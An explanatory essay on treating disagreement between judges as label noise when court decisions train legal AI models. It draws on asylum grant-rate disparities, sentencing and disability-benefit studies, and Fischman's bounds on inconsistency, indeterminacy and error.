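# Judicial disagreement as label noise in legal training data

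## Court decisions as training labels

Researchers use collections of court decisions to train machine-learning models that predict or apply the law. Each entry pairs the facts of a case with a label, usually the judge's decision, which the model learns to reproduce. This does no harm when any competent judge would have decided the same way, but competent judges often disagree, particularly where the law uses open-ended terms. The label then depends partly on which judge heard the case.

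In a hypothetical asylum case, a man handed out leaflets for an opposition party, received two threatening phone calls and left his country. His claim depends on whether he has a "well-founded fear" of persecution. The judge who hears the case finds that he does and grants asylum. Another judge of the same court, given the same file and testimony, would have thought two phone calls too little and denied the claim. The data set records only "granted" because only the first judge decided the case. Such disagreement also occurs in practice, and grant rates differ widely even among judges of the same immigration court. It is therefore unclear what the training label should be.

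"Well-founded fear" and, in accident law, "reasonable care" are standards, legal norms in open-ended terms that take judgment to apply. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, leaves a court little to decide in most cases beyond facts like how fast the car was going. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while courts give a standard its content afterwards, when they apply it to what someone has already done. Rules tend to cost more to write than standards but less to apply.

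This timing makes decided cases look attractive as training examples. The asylum statute doesn't mention leaflets or phone calls, so anyone who wants to know how the standard treats them has to read decisions. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023), which first circulated in 2022, proposed that AI systems learn standards from their past applications. It described a system that turned court opinions into sequences of situation, action and reward, with the court's view of each action as the reward.

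### Labels, ground truth and noise

Developers use the term "ground truth" for the labels they treat as true in training or testing. The term comes from remote sensing, where it meant a measurement made on the ground to check an image taken from above. A court's decision can look like such a measurement. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, argue that people construct every ground truth by choosing the categories, the sources and whose word counts. One of their examples is a widely used mushroom data set whose maker put species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class, so later users cannot tell which mushrooms were the doubtful ones. A coder of asylum decisions does something similar if she labels every result short of a full grant "denied", including cases that failed on a missed deadline and cases in which the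 applicant got a lesser form of protection.

A hard label gives each case a single outcome, while a soft label gives a probability or a vote share for each outcome. If five of seven judges find a violation of a right, the hard label is "violation" and the soft label is 5/7, or about 0.71. In language technology, the hard label usually comes from a majority vote among annotators. Plank (2022) points out in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that this makes sense for deciding whether a picture contains a bird, but much less sense for deciding whether a comment is toxic.

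The argument about judges relies mostly on two further terms, label noise and label variation. Label noise means that recorded labels differ from the correct ones, so anyone who uses the term assumes that correct labels exist. Label variation means that competent people label the same item differently, with no assumption that any of them is wrong. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be right. She distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from both.

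Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, likewise count a label as an error when the annotator had no valid reason for it, for example because she misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button. They report an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. That figure concerns matters of taste and helpfulness, so it is not a basis for estimating error in court decisions. Legal data do contain plain errors, however, such as when a clerk enters the wrong outcome or a judge overlooks a statute that settles the case.

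Noise comes in kinds that do different damage. Write $y$ for the correct label of a case, $\tilde y$ for the recorded one and $x$ for the facts. The noise is then the probability

$$P(\tilde y \neq y \mid y, x).$$

If every case has the same probability of being mislabeled, the noise is random, as clerical errors nearly are. Suppose that 40 percent of claims deserve a grant and one label in ten flips at random. The recorded grant rate is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 42 percent. For any given set of facts, the correct label is still more common than the wrong one, so more data reduces the effect of the errors.

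Label noise is class-dependent when the error rate varies with the correct label. If 40 percent of claims are good, a tribunal that wrongly denies 20 percent of the good claims and wrongly grants 5 percent of the bad ones will grant 35 percent of all claims. Someone who knew both error rates could correct for them, but in law nobody has a set of known correct outcomes from which to calculate them.

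Case-dependent noise varies with the facts of the case. Judges might get the easy claims right and err on the close ones, or most of them might share a mistaken belief about how people behave under threat. Where that belief affects the decision, most of the recorded labels would be wrong, and training on more examples would only reinforce the mistake. If judicial disagreement is noise, it is probably largely case-dependent, since judges who split over a claim based on two phone calls would be unlikely to split over one from a man with a prison record and torture scars.

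### A court compared with an annotation team

In a well-run annotation project, several people label the same items separately under written guidelines, so that the project leader can measure how often they agree and resolve conflicts. Most court cases get one label from one judge, so there is no second label to show whether the case was hard. The judge has heard far more than an annotator would, from two sides with strong incentives to expose weaknesses in each other's accounts, and in many courts must give reasons for the result. A judge's label may well be better informed than an annotator's, but the data set offers no way to check this.

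Some courts sit in panels, whose votes resemble the labels of a small annotation team. These courts issue one binding ruling and record any dissents. Xu and Plank present this practice as a model for AI systems that must reach a single decision without hiding disagreement. However, the votes aren't independent labels, because the judges confer before they vote and may give up a dissent for the sake of unity.

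Appeals partly serve as adjudication, the step in which a senior annotator settles conflicts. An appeal happens only if someone, usually the loser, brings it, and most decisions are never reviewed. On many questions, an appeal court considers whether the decision below was defensible, not what it would have decided itself. An affirmed judgment is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than a fresh second label would be.

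Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, tested how these features affect a model. They used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial: 5,902 from Chambers of seven judges and 191 from the Grand Chamber, the 17-judge body with the final word. They took the Grand Chamber's decisions as ground truth and treated every Chamber decision as a label of unknown final value, because the Grand Chamber might have decided otherwise. They call this label indeterminacy and distinguish it from the older question of whether the law itself requires one outcome.

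Steging and Zbiegień then trained the same language model under nine schemes for handling the Chamber cases. One scheme used the Chamber's decisions unchanged, another used the share of the seven judges who found a violation, a third recorded a violation if at least one judge voted for one, and a fourth kept only the unanimous cases. For one test case, the model's average score for a violation was 0.93 under the single-vote scheme and 0.02 under the unanimous-only scheme. Part of that gap follows from the design, since the single-vote scheme turns some findings of no violation into violations. The Grand Chamber test set has only 34 cases and the results vary widely from one training set to the next, so the experiment can't show which scheme is best, and they don't claim that it does. Still, the facts and votes stayed the same throughout, and changing how the cases were coded was enough to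 reverse a prediction.

### Random assignment

When each case has only one label, researchers can detect disagreement between judges only by comparing their decisions across many cases, and the comparison is fair only if the judges hear similar cases. If one immigration judge hears mostly detained applicants without lawyers, and another hears mostly free applicants with lawyers, a difference in how often they rule for the applicant is weak evidence that the judges would decide the same case differently.

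Many courts assign each new case to a judge at random, or nearly so, to spread the work and stop parties from picking their judge. Over several hundred cases, each judge then gets about the same mix of strong and weak claims, so a gap in decision rates that is too large for chance must come from the judges.

Let $Y_i(j)$ be the outcome that case $i$ would get from judge $j$. The data contain only one of these values per case, the one for the judge who heard it. Random assignment doesn't give us the missing values, but it makes the average over the cases judge $j$ heard an unbiased estimate of the average $j$ would have produced over all the court's cases. We can therefore estimate a colleague's general severity, but not how that colleague would have decided the case of the man with the leaflets.

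The inference holds only among judges who draw cases from the same pool, in the same court and period, and courts make exceptions to random assignment for related cases and specialist lists. Even when cases are assigned randomly at filing, parties who learn which judge they have drawn may settle or withdraw, so the cases that reach a decision can differ between judges.

### The selection of disputes

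Even perfect random assignment only balances the cases that courts get to decide. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that these are not a random sample of disputes. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out the model behind the claim. Place every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of what the law demands. The legal standard is a point on that line: the plaintiff wins every case at or beyond it and loses every case before it. Both sides know where the point is, but each estimates the position of its own case with some error. Let $P_p$ and $P_d$ be the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins. They go to trial when

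$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J},$$

where $C$ is the two sides' joint cost of a trial, $S$ their joint cost of settling and $J$ the damages at stake. In words, they fight when they disagree about the odds by more than a trial would cost them.

The parties disagree most about the plaintiff's odds of winning when a case is near the threshold. If the plaintiff places the case exactly on the threshold and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower, their estimates are 50 and 16 percent, a gap of 34 points. If both place it two standard deviations lower than before, the gap shrinks to about 2 points. With damages of 100,000 and a trial that costs 20,000 more than a settlement, the first pair goes to court and the second settles, so the cases left for courts to decide are the close ones.

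This model describes disagreement between parties. It extends to judges on the plausible assumption that facts which divide the parties also tend to divide judges. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 disputes are close and 800 are clear, and two randomly chosen judges would disagree on 40 percent of the close ones and 2 percent of the clear ones. They would disagree on 9.6 percent of all the disputes. If 150 close and 180 clear disputes reach a judgment and the rest settle, the judges would disagree on about 19 percent of those 330, about twice the overall rate, even though the judges have not changed. The legal standard also applies to conduct that never leads to a dispute, such as that of the millions of drivers who brake in time.

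Klerman and Lee find that nearly all models and most data confirm the general claim that litigated cases are not a random sample. The more specific claim that close cases go to trial has less support. In models where one side knows more than the other, selection depends on which side has the information. If defendants know whether they are liable, those who are liable settle, and the plaintiffs who go to trial lose more often. A study of medical malpractice files is consistent with this, as 10 percent of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those that did not. Thirteenth-century English prosecutions show the reverse pattern, with juries finding guilt in 82 percent of the litigated cases and 37 percent of the settled ones. Both results show selection, but neither measures how close the cases were.

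By contrast, *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) reports that settlements and court awards in New York had remarkably similar distributions. This would be consistent with little or no selection, but the paper adds that generalized versions of the usual models can also explain the data.

The strength of the effect also depends on the court. Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at around two-thirds in the United States and often at 20 percent or lower elsewhere, so decided cases in many other countries should be more representative of all disputes. An asylum claim has no private defendant who could pay to end it, and whatever filters such claims before they reach a judge works differently. Cases are filtered again on their way to higher courts. The Strasbourg training data contain a violation in 87 percent of the Chamber cases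 and 63 percent of the Grand Chamber cases, so a model trained only on the highest court's decisions would learn from an unusual set. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), a comparison of published and unpublished employment discrimination cases, calls it hazardous to generalize from appellate cases for this reason. A rate of disagreement measured in decided civil cases probably overstates disagreement over everything the standard governs, but nobody has established by how much.

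### Three readings of the disagreement

The right label for the claim of the man with the leaflets still depends on how judicial disagreement is interpreted. If it is noise around a right answer, his claim has a correct outcome, one of the two judges missed it, and the recorded label may be wrong. If it is a distribution worth learning, the label should be the share of competent judges who would grant the claim. If it is evidence that the legal standard leaves the outcome open, the law required neither a grant nor a denial, and both decisions could be lawful.

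## Differences between judges on randomly assigned cases

When a court assigns its cases at random, the gap between two judges' decision rates sets a minimum for how often they would disagree on the same cases. Suppose one judge would grant 60 percent of the court's claims and a colleague 40 percent. They must differ on at least 20 percent of the claims, and they may differ on many more, since the colleague might grant claims that the first judge would deny. The legal scholar Joshua Fischman has derived formal bounds of this kind. Experiments can measure disagreement directly by giving several judges the same file. Comparing decision rates is cruder, but it can draw on hundreds of thousands of real decisions.

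### Asylum and *Refugee Roulette*

Much of the evidence comes from asylum cases in the United States. People who come forward on their own first see an asylum officer, and those the officer turns down usually go on to an immigration judge. People whom the government is already trying to deport apply to the judge directly. Appeals go to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to a federal court of appeals.

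Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analyzed decisions from all four levels of the asylum system: 133,000 by 884 asylum officers, 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, 126,000 by the Board and 4,215 by the courts of appeals. Their most telling comparisons hold the office and the applicants' nationality fixed. In one regional asylum office, some officers granted no Chinese claims, while others granted as many as 68 percent. For 60 percent of the officers there, the grant rate for Chinese claims differed from the office average by more than half of that average. (With an average of 40 percent, that would mean a rate below 20 or above 60.) In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5 percent chance of winning asylum with one judge and an 88 percent chance with another.

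The gap between the highest and lowest rates could be due to just two unusual judges, so the other judges' rates matter too. Auerbach and Sobel (2026) reexamine these figures in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*. Twenty-three Miami judges had each heard at least 50 Colombian cases, and dropping the highest and lowest rates only reduces the gap from 83 points to 71. For Chinese applicants in Los Angeles, doing the same reduces it from 72 points to 50. Unusual judges therefore explain some of the spread in Los Angeles but little of it in Miami.

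Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also found that grant rates varied with the judge's gender and earlier career. Female judges granted asylum more often than male judges. Because a clerk assigns the cases at random, differences in the strength of the claims are unlikely to explain this gap, but other differences between the judges, such as their earlier careers, might.

### Adjusting for the recorded facts

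The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the U.S. Congress, instead adjusted statistically for differences between cases. GAO's *U.S. Asylum System* (2008) covered more than 198,000 decisions from 19 courts between October 1994 and April 2007. The adjustments included nationality, legal representation, the period of the decision and whether the applicant had met the one-year filing deadline, as well as the judge's gender and experience. Large differences between judges remained. In 14 of the 19 courts, among people who had first applied on their own initiative, the odds of winning were at least four times as high before the most generous judge as before the strictest. A fourfold difference in odds is, for example, the difference between a 20 percent chance and a 50 percent chance.

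A second GAO study, published in 2016, estimated how likely judges with the same recorded characteristics were to grant asylum to a representative applicant. Auerbach and Sobel report that, for 2007 to 2014, the range expected to contain this likelihood for 95 percent of such judges was 47 percentage points wide for people who had applied on their own initiative and 57 points wide for those already facing deportation.

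Neither study had data on the merits, such as whether the applicant's story was believable or the documents looked forged. Random assignment balances these unrecorded facts between judges. The adjustments can correct for some known departures from random assignment but can't replace it.

### Threats to the comparison

Comparisons between courts lack this protection. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Chinese applicants won 76 percent of their cases in Orlando and 7 percent in Atlanta, but the two courts may have received quite different Chinese claims. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research organization that publishes each immigration judge's record, followed 61 judges who served in more than one court. According to TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, one of them denied 27 percent of claims at the main New York court and 82 percent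 after moving to a court for detained applicants in the same city. The median difference was only about 9 points, but this extreme case shows how much a judge's rate can depend on the docket.

Specialist dockets, such as those for detained people or children, can have the same effect within a court. Reassignment is another problem, because the judge who signed the decision may not be the one who was randomly assigned. In the data that Auerbach and Sobel use, different judges held the first and last hearings in 28.7 percent of cases.

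Small caseloads create gaps of their own. TRAC reports a judge's rate only after 100 decisions. A judge who would grant half of all claims in the long run has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05,$$

or 5 points, over 100 cases. With 50 identical judges of this kind, luck alone would put about 22 points between the highest rate and the lowest. San Francisco had 50 judges and a range of 90 points in TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), which chance can't explain. A range of 10 points in a small court might reflect no real difference at all.

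Legal representation is harder to adjust for, because the judge may affect who gets a lawyer. Applicants with lawyers win more often, which is a reason to adjust for having one, as GAO did. But in more than 10 percent of Auerbach and Sobel's cases, applicants settled whether they would have a lawyer only after the first hearing, when they usually knew who the judge was. If people who draw a harsh judge give up on finding a lawyer, adjusting for lawyers removes part of the judge's own effect. People facing deportation may also decide whether to apply at all once they know the judge. If weak claims go forward mainly before lenient judges, the measured gap between judges will be too small.

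For these reasons, Auerbach and Sobel reanalyzed only applications filed before a judge was assigned, 92,218 in all, from May 2007 to September 2014. They compared the assigned judge with another judge who was scheduled to be in court on the day of the first hearing. They found limited disparity and substantial potential agreement, and they consider the earlier conclusions exaggerated.

Their comparison with a typical colleague describes an ordinary applicant's risk better than the gap between a court's two most extreme judges does. However, they code every result other than a grant as "not granted", and only about 40 percent of their cases ended in a grant or a denial. The rest were withdrawn, abandoned or closed in some other way. If 40 of 100 cases reach a ruling and two judges would disagree on half of those, they disagree on 50 percent of the rulings but only 20 percent of the cases.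 The other 60 cases count as agreement, although neither judge applied the asylum standard to them. A developer who trains a model on grants and denials needs the disagreement rate among rulings, but that rate is also imperfect because the judge may influence which cases reach a ruling.

### The asylum bench in 2025 and 2026

Grant rates have since fallen sharply. In *Asylum Decisions* (2025), the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), the Justice Department agency that runs the immigration courts, reports 32,384 grants and 38,526 denials in fiscal year 2024, a grant rate of 46 percent. For fiscal year 2025 it reports 26,545 grants and 82,263 denials, a rate of 24 percent. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 5.5 percent, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026).

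These rates depend on which cases are counted. If the 2025 total includes abandoned, withdrawn and closed cases, the grant rate is 10 percent instead of 24. The Los Angeles Times article *Asylum approvals plummet as fearful immigrants skip hearings* (2026) reported that about 41 percent of cases decided in January 2026 were counted as abandoned, partly because frightened applicants skipped their hearings. In *It's Nearly Impossible to Get Asylum in Chicago Immigration Court*, Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen found that one new Chicago judge had granted 13 of 802 cases, or 1.6 percent. He had ruled 511 abandoned and denied 212, so his grant rate was 5.8 percent when only grants and denials are counted.

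The bench changed at the same time. TRAC counts 279 judges who were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, equal to 38 percent of the bench at the end of 2024. The firings disproportionately affected judges who often ruled for applicants. Cottrell (2025) reported in *How firing 57% of the bench remade SF's immigration court* that 11 of the 12 judges fired in San Francisco in 2025 had granted asylum or other relief in more than 90 percent of their cases. A New York Times analysis, summarized in The New Republic's *Asylum Rates Plummet Thanks to Secret Orders From Trump Officials*, put the approval rate at about 46 percent for the fired judges, 15 percent for those who stayed and 6 percent for the new hires.

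It is less clear whether the spread between judges has narrowed. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest judges' denial rates in each of five courts, using figures from successive TRAC reports. The first two columns come from TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*.

| Court | 2008–2010 | 2011–2016 | 2016–2021 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
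| New York | 64 | 57 | 90 | 89 |
| San Francisco | 60 | 82 | 87 | 90 |
| Boston | 12 | 38 | 63 | 80 |
| Miami | 28 | 34 | 26 | 29 |
| Houston | 33 | 29 | 11 | 29 |

Some of the growth reflects larger courts, since a range tends to widen as judges join. New York had 31 judges in the second column and 79 in the last. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) still shows a wide spread, with judges' grant rates ranging from 4.8 to 97.1 percent in San Francisco and from 2.6 to 92.4 percent in New York. But those figures pool six years of decisions, most of them from before the dismissals, and the San Francisco court has since closed.

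The current spread is probably much smaller. If judges have equal caseloads and grant 5.5 percent of claims on average, at most 11 percent of judges can be granting half or more of the claims they hear. Two judges who each grant 5.5 percent can disagree on at most 11 percent of claims. TRAC's rates for individual judges can't be used to measure how much the spread has narrowed, because they still pool six years of decisions.

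New appointments explain only part of the change. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three quarters of them denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, with an average increase of 33 percentage points. The law also changed between those years. The Asylumist's *rumors of asylums death have been greatly somewhat slightly exaggerated* (2026), a practitioner's account, attributes much of the rise in denials to two changes affecting people who arrived at the Mexican border. A Chicago judge dismissed in July told Fitzpatrick and colleagues that she was deciding cases very differently than she had two or three years earlier because of new Board rulings.

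Judges also faced pressure to deny asylum. Trainers told new judges to grant it only in rare circumstances, according to people familiar with the training cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Immigration Judges Pushed to Deny Asylum* (2026). The Justice Department says it is restoring integrity to the system by following the law, according to NPR's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (2026). A data set does not show whether a judge denied asylum because a new rule required it or because she feared for her job.

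### Sentencing and disability benefits

The United States twice changed how much freedom federal judges had in criminal sentencing, which allows a comparison over time. Until 1987, judges could choose almost any sentence up to a statutory maximum. Mandatory guidelines then limited them, in most cases, to a narrow range based on the offense and the defendant's record. In 2005, the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*.

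Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, compared judges with similar caseloads before and after the sentencing guidelines took effect. In 1986 and 1987, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months. Between 1988 and 1993, the difference was about 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The guidelines thus reduced the relative gap by roughly a third. These figures measure the sentences judges pronounced. Before the guidelines, parole officials decided when many prisoners were released, which may have evened out some of the differences in time served. Under the guidelines, the prosecutor's choice of charges had more influence on the sentence, which a comparison of judges doesn't capture.

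Differences between judges grew again after *Booker* restored their discretion. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, used data on more than 600,000 defendants and found that these differences had doubled. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared how far the sentences of judges in the same courthouse departed from the guideline minimum, and found that the differences had grown in most of the 30 cities it studied.

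The same problem occurs in disability benefits, where the system handles far more claims. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, compared the examiners who make the first decision on claims for U.S. disability insurance. They estimated that 23 percent of applicants were on the margin, meaning that the result depended on which examiner they were assigned. This figure is easier to interpret than a range between two extremes because it is a share of applicants. The estimate assumes that a strict examiner would deny everyone a lenient one would deny. If examiners also differ in which claims they find convincing, the true share is higher.

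### Inconsistency as the price of independence

Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar, replied to *Refugee Roulette* in *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice* (2007). He accepted that inconsistency does harm, but argued that some of it is unavoidable when adjudicators decide for themselves, and that some remedies would be worse. A government could make grant rates converge by punishing judges whose rates stand out, but those judges would then have a reason to decide by the average instead of the evidence. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues had declined to recommend quotas and instead proposed better training and more independent appeals.

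Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, made a similar point about the dismissals in Singh's *US asylum rates plunge to 7% under Trump, 'activist' judges replaced*. He described the earlier spread of grant rates as what independent adjudication looks like. The recent figures support Legomsky to the extent that uniform outcomes can come from pressure as well as from better judgment. But his argument concerns remedies, and a society can tolerate disagreement between two judges for the sake of independence and still believe that one of them got the case wrong.

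### Predicting the outcome from the judge

*Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (Dunn, Sagun, Şirin and Chen, 2017) reports that a model using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality predicted the final outcome with about 80 percent accuracy when a case opened, before anyone had heard the evidence.

That doesn't mean the evidence was irrelevant in 80 percent of cases. Nationality is legitimately informative, since some governments persecute more people than others. The figure also needs a baseline, because a model can do well by always predicting the more common outcome. Always predicting "denied" would have been right for 76 percent of the grants and denials in fiscal year 2025 and about 94 percent of asylum decisions in June 2026.

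The result is still a reason for caution about training labels. In a hypothetical court, two judges apply the same legal standard to randomly assigned cases, but one grants 90 percent of claims and the other 10 percent. A model given only the judge's identity could predict 90 percent of the outcomes correctly without learning what a "well-founded fear" is. The judges would still influence the labels if the developer removed their identities from the data. With equal caseloads, the model would learn an average grant probability of 50 percent. It would learn 70 percent if the lenient judge had heard three quarters of the cases, and 10 percent if that judge had been fired before data collection began.

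## Inconsistency, indeterminacy and error

Two judges who each grant half of a court's claims may agree on every case, if they grant the same half, or on none, if each grants exactly the claims that the other would deny. If they toss coins, they will agree about half the time. Their grant rates are 50 percent in all three situations. Even perfect agreement would not mean that they apply the law correctly, since they may share mistakes.

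Fischman (2014) defined three separate quantities in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*. The inconsistency rate is the probability that two randomly chosen judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently. The indeterminacy rate is the share of cases in which the law does not require one outcome. The error rate is the share of decisions that conflict with an outcome the law does require.

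The inconsistency rate depends only on what the judges would decide. The indeterminacy and error rates also depend on what the law requires, which legal theorists disagree about. Fischman works out which combinations of these two rates fit the judges' decisions and leaves readers to apply their own view of the law.

Error here means a wrong result. If a judge grants a good claim for a bad reason, the label is still correct, though a model trained on her written opinion might learn the bad reason. In asylum cases, a judge can reach a wrong result by disbelieving a truthful applicant or by misreading the "well-founded fear" standard.

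### Bounds for two judges

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of the same pool of claims that two judges would grant, and let $a$ be the share that both would grant. The first judge alone would grant $p_1 - a$ and the second alone $p_2 - a$, so they disagree on a share

$$D = p_1 + p_2 - 2a.$$

Random assignment lets researchers estimate $p_1$ and $p_2$ but not $a$. Still, $a$ has limits. It can't exceed the lower of the two rates. It can't be below zero, or below $p_1 + p_2 - 1$, since two judges who each grant 70 percent of claims must overlap on at least 40 percent. Putting these limits into the formula gives

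$$|p_1 - p_2| \;\le\; D \;\le\; \min(p_1 + p_2,\; 2 - p_1 - p_2).$$

Take judges who grant 20 and 35 percent. If the second grants everything the first does and some further claims, they disagree on 15 percent of cases. If they never grant the same claim, they disagree on 55 percent. (In the draft that Fischman circulated for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the upper figure is 45 percent, but that is the share of cases both judges would deny.)

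U.S. Supreme Court justices vote on the same cases, so their actual disagreement can be compared with the range their overall voting rates allow. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 percent of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62 percent. Those rates are consistent with disagreement in anywhere from 33 to 91 percent of cases. The two justices actually disagreed in 41 percent. Ginsburg but not Thomas took the liberal side in 37 percent, and Thomas but not Ginsburg did so in 4 percent. Had they voted independently at the same rates, they would have disagreed in about 55 percent.

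Disagreement between two judges is at its minimum when one grants every claim the other grants. Fischman calls such judges monotonic. Two judges come close to this if they rank claims in the same order and differ mainly in how strong a claim must be to succeed. That is more plausible within one area of law than across a mixed docket, and it depends on how outcomes are coded. In employment discrimination, for example, the judges least willing to rule for employees in typical cases might be the most sympathetic to claims of reverse discrimination. If a coder records every win for an employee as the same outcome, one of these judges and a judge with the opposite leanings can have similar rates and still disagree often.

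Splitting the cases by type can reveal some of this hidden disagreement. Suppose that half of a court's claims come from political activists and half from religious converts. One judge grants 80 percent of the activists' claims and 20 percent of the converts', while a colleague does the reverse. Both grant 50 percent overall, so their pooled rates are consistent with no disagreement. But their rates differ by 60 points within each group, so they must disagree on at least 60 percent of the cases.

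Fischman points out that settlement could keep judges' disagreement well above the minimum, even though lawyers mostly agree on what makes a case strong. In Priest and Klein's model, the strong and weak cases settle and the close ones go to court. Judges who would rank all disputes alike might have no common ranking of the few that remain, so their disagreement could be close to the maximum.

### A court of seven judges

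For a larger court, the inconsistency rate is the average of $D$ over all pairs of judges. Fischman gives the example of an invented court whose seven judges grant 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 percent of claims. If all seven rank the claims identically, every pair disagrees as little as its grant rates allow, and the inconsistency rate is 21 percent.

Disagreement is greatest when the grants are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. The seven rates add up to 230 percent, so the average claim would win before 2.3 of the seven judges. With the most even spread, 70 percent of claims would win before two judges and 30 percent before three. Judges disagree in 2 × 5 = 10 of the 21 pairs when a claim wins before two of them, and in 3 × 4 = 12 pairs when it wins before three. The average is 10.6 pairs, or 50.5 percent. The inconsistency rate of this court is therefore between 21 and 50.5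 percent.

Suppose that every case has one right answer and that the law requires a grant in a share $g$ of them. A judge who grants a share $p$ must be wrong in at least a share $|p - g|$ of the cases. The average of this minimum across judges is smallest when $g$ equals the median judge's rate, which is 30 percent here. The judges' rates are then 20, 10, 5, 0, 5, 20 and 30 points away from it, so if they have equal caseloads, at least 12.9 percent of all decisions are wrong. The true error rate could be much higher. It is this low only if the median judge is always right and each of the others differs from her solely by being too strict or too lenient.

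If we instead assume that no judge ever errs, the law must permit both outcomes whenever two judges would decide a case differently. The strictest and the most lenient judge differ on at least 50 percent of cases, so at least half of the cases are indeterminate. This figure depends only on the two extreme judges, so appointing one unusually strict or lenient judge can change it a lot. The minimum error rate is less sensitive because it averages over all seven judges.

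### The indeterminacy-error curve

Many people would accept some indeterminacy and some error. Let $u$ be the share of indeterminate cases. A judge who never errs must grant the share $g$ that the law requires her to grant, and may grant up to $g + u$. If her rate falls outside that band, she errs in at least as many cases as the distance to its nearer edge. With $J$ judges and equal caseloads, the minimum error rate is

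$$e(u) = \min_g \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[\max(g - p_j, 0) + \max(p_j - g - u, 0)\big].$$

If 10 percent of the cases are indeterminate, the band that produces the least error in the seven-judge court runs from 25 to 35 percent. Three judges fall inside it. The other four are 15, 5, 15 and 25 points outside, a total of 60, and 60 divided by seven is 8.6. The same calculation for other values of $u$ gives the rest of the curve:

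| Cases assumed indeterminate (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum error rate (%) | 12.9 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0 |

The curve gets flatter because a wider band reduces the error only of judges who are still outside it. The decision rates rule out every combination below the curve. They don't favor any combination above it, so nobody can use them to choose between a court with 20 percent indeterminacy and 6 percent error and one with no indeterminacy and 13 percent error. (There is also an upper limit on error, but a court would reach it only if the majority of its judges were wrong in every case that has a right answer.)

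A reader needs a view of the law to pick a point. In a piece published by the D.C. Bar, an appeals judge estimated that 5 to 15 percent of disputes before the court have no clear answer. In the seven-judge court, that would put the minimum error rate between 7 and 11 percent. The same judge classed another 35 to 45 percent of cases as hard, meaning that both sides have a respectable argument but one proves stronger on careful review. Counting these as indeterminate too brings the total to about 50 percent, where the minimum error rate is zero. The minimum error rate therefore depends heavily on whether a stronger argument for one outcome makes the other legally wrong.

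### Chinese asylum claims in New York

Fischman applied the method to data of the kind used in *Refugee Roulette*. To keep the cases as similar as he could, he used 2,593 claims by Chinese applicants that the New York immigration court decided in 2003, all from people who had first applied on their own initiative. He left out people who sought asylum only after the government began to deport them, since many were in detention and a clerk may not have assigned their cases at random.

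Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, grant rates were spread fairly evenly from 2 to 89 percent. The estimated inconsistency rate is between 28.8 and 51.7 percent. Allowing for sampling error, Fischman gives a 99 percent confidence interval of 26.6 to 51.7 percent. The upper end excludes very little, because judges deciding by coin toss would disagree about half the time. The lower end is more informative, because it implies that more than a quarter of the results would have changed if the court had reassigned every claim to another judge at random.

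If each claim had one right answer, at least 20 percent of the decisions were wrong, and if a fifth of the claims were indeterminate, at least 10 percent of the decisions were still wrong. At least 84 percent of the claims must have been indeterminate for no decision to be wrong. The appeals judge's categories would allow at most half of all cases to be indeterminate, and even at that limit some of these decisions must have been wrong.

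These figures come from the conference draft, not the published article. Fischman warned the conference participants that he had made mistakes with the bootstrap, the resampling method behind the confidence interval, though he expected the results to change little. The main uncertainty arises because no case has a second decision, so even unlimited data on single-judge decisions would give a range for the inconsistency rate rather than a single value.

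The 20 percent figure also matters to a developer who doesn't believe every claim has a right answer. A model that is given the facts of a claim but not the judge's name makes one prediction per claim. By the arithmetic used for error, those predictions will conflict with at least 20 percent of the decisions of randomly assigned judges. The model could therefore match at most about 80 percent of the labels on new cases from this court, even if it always gave the legally correct answer.

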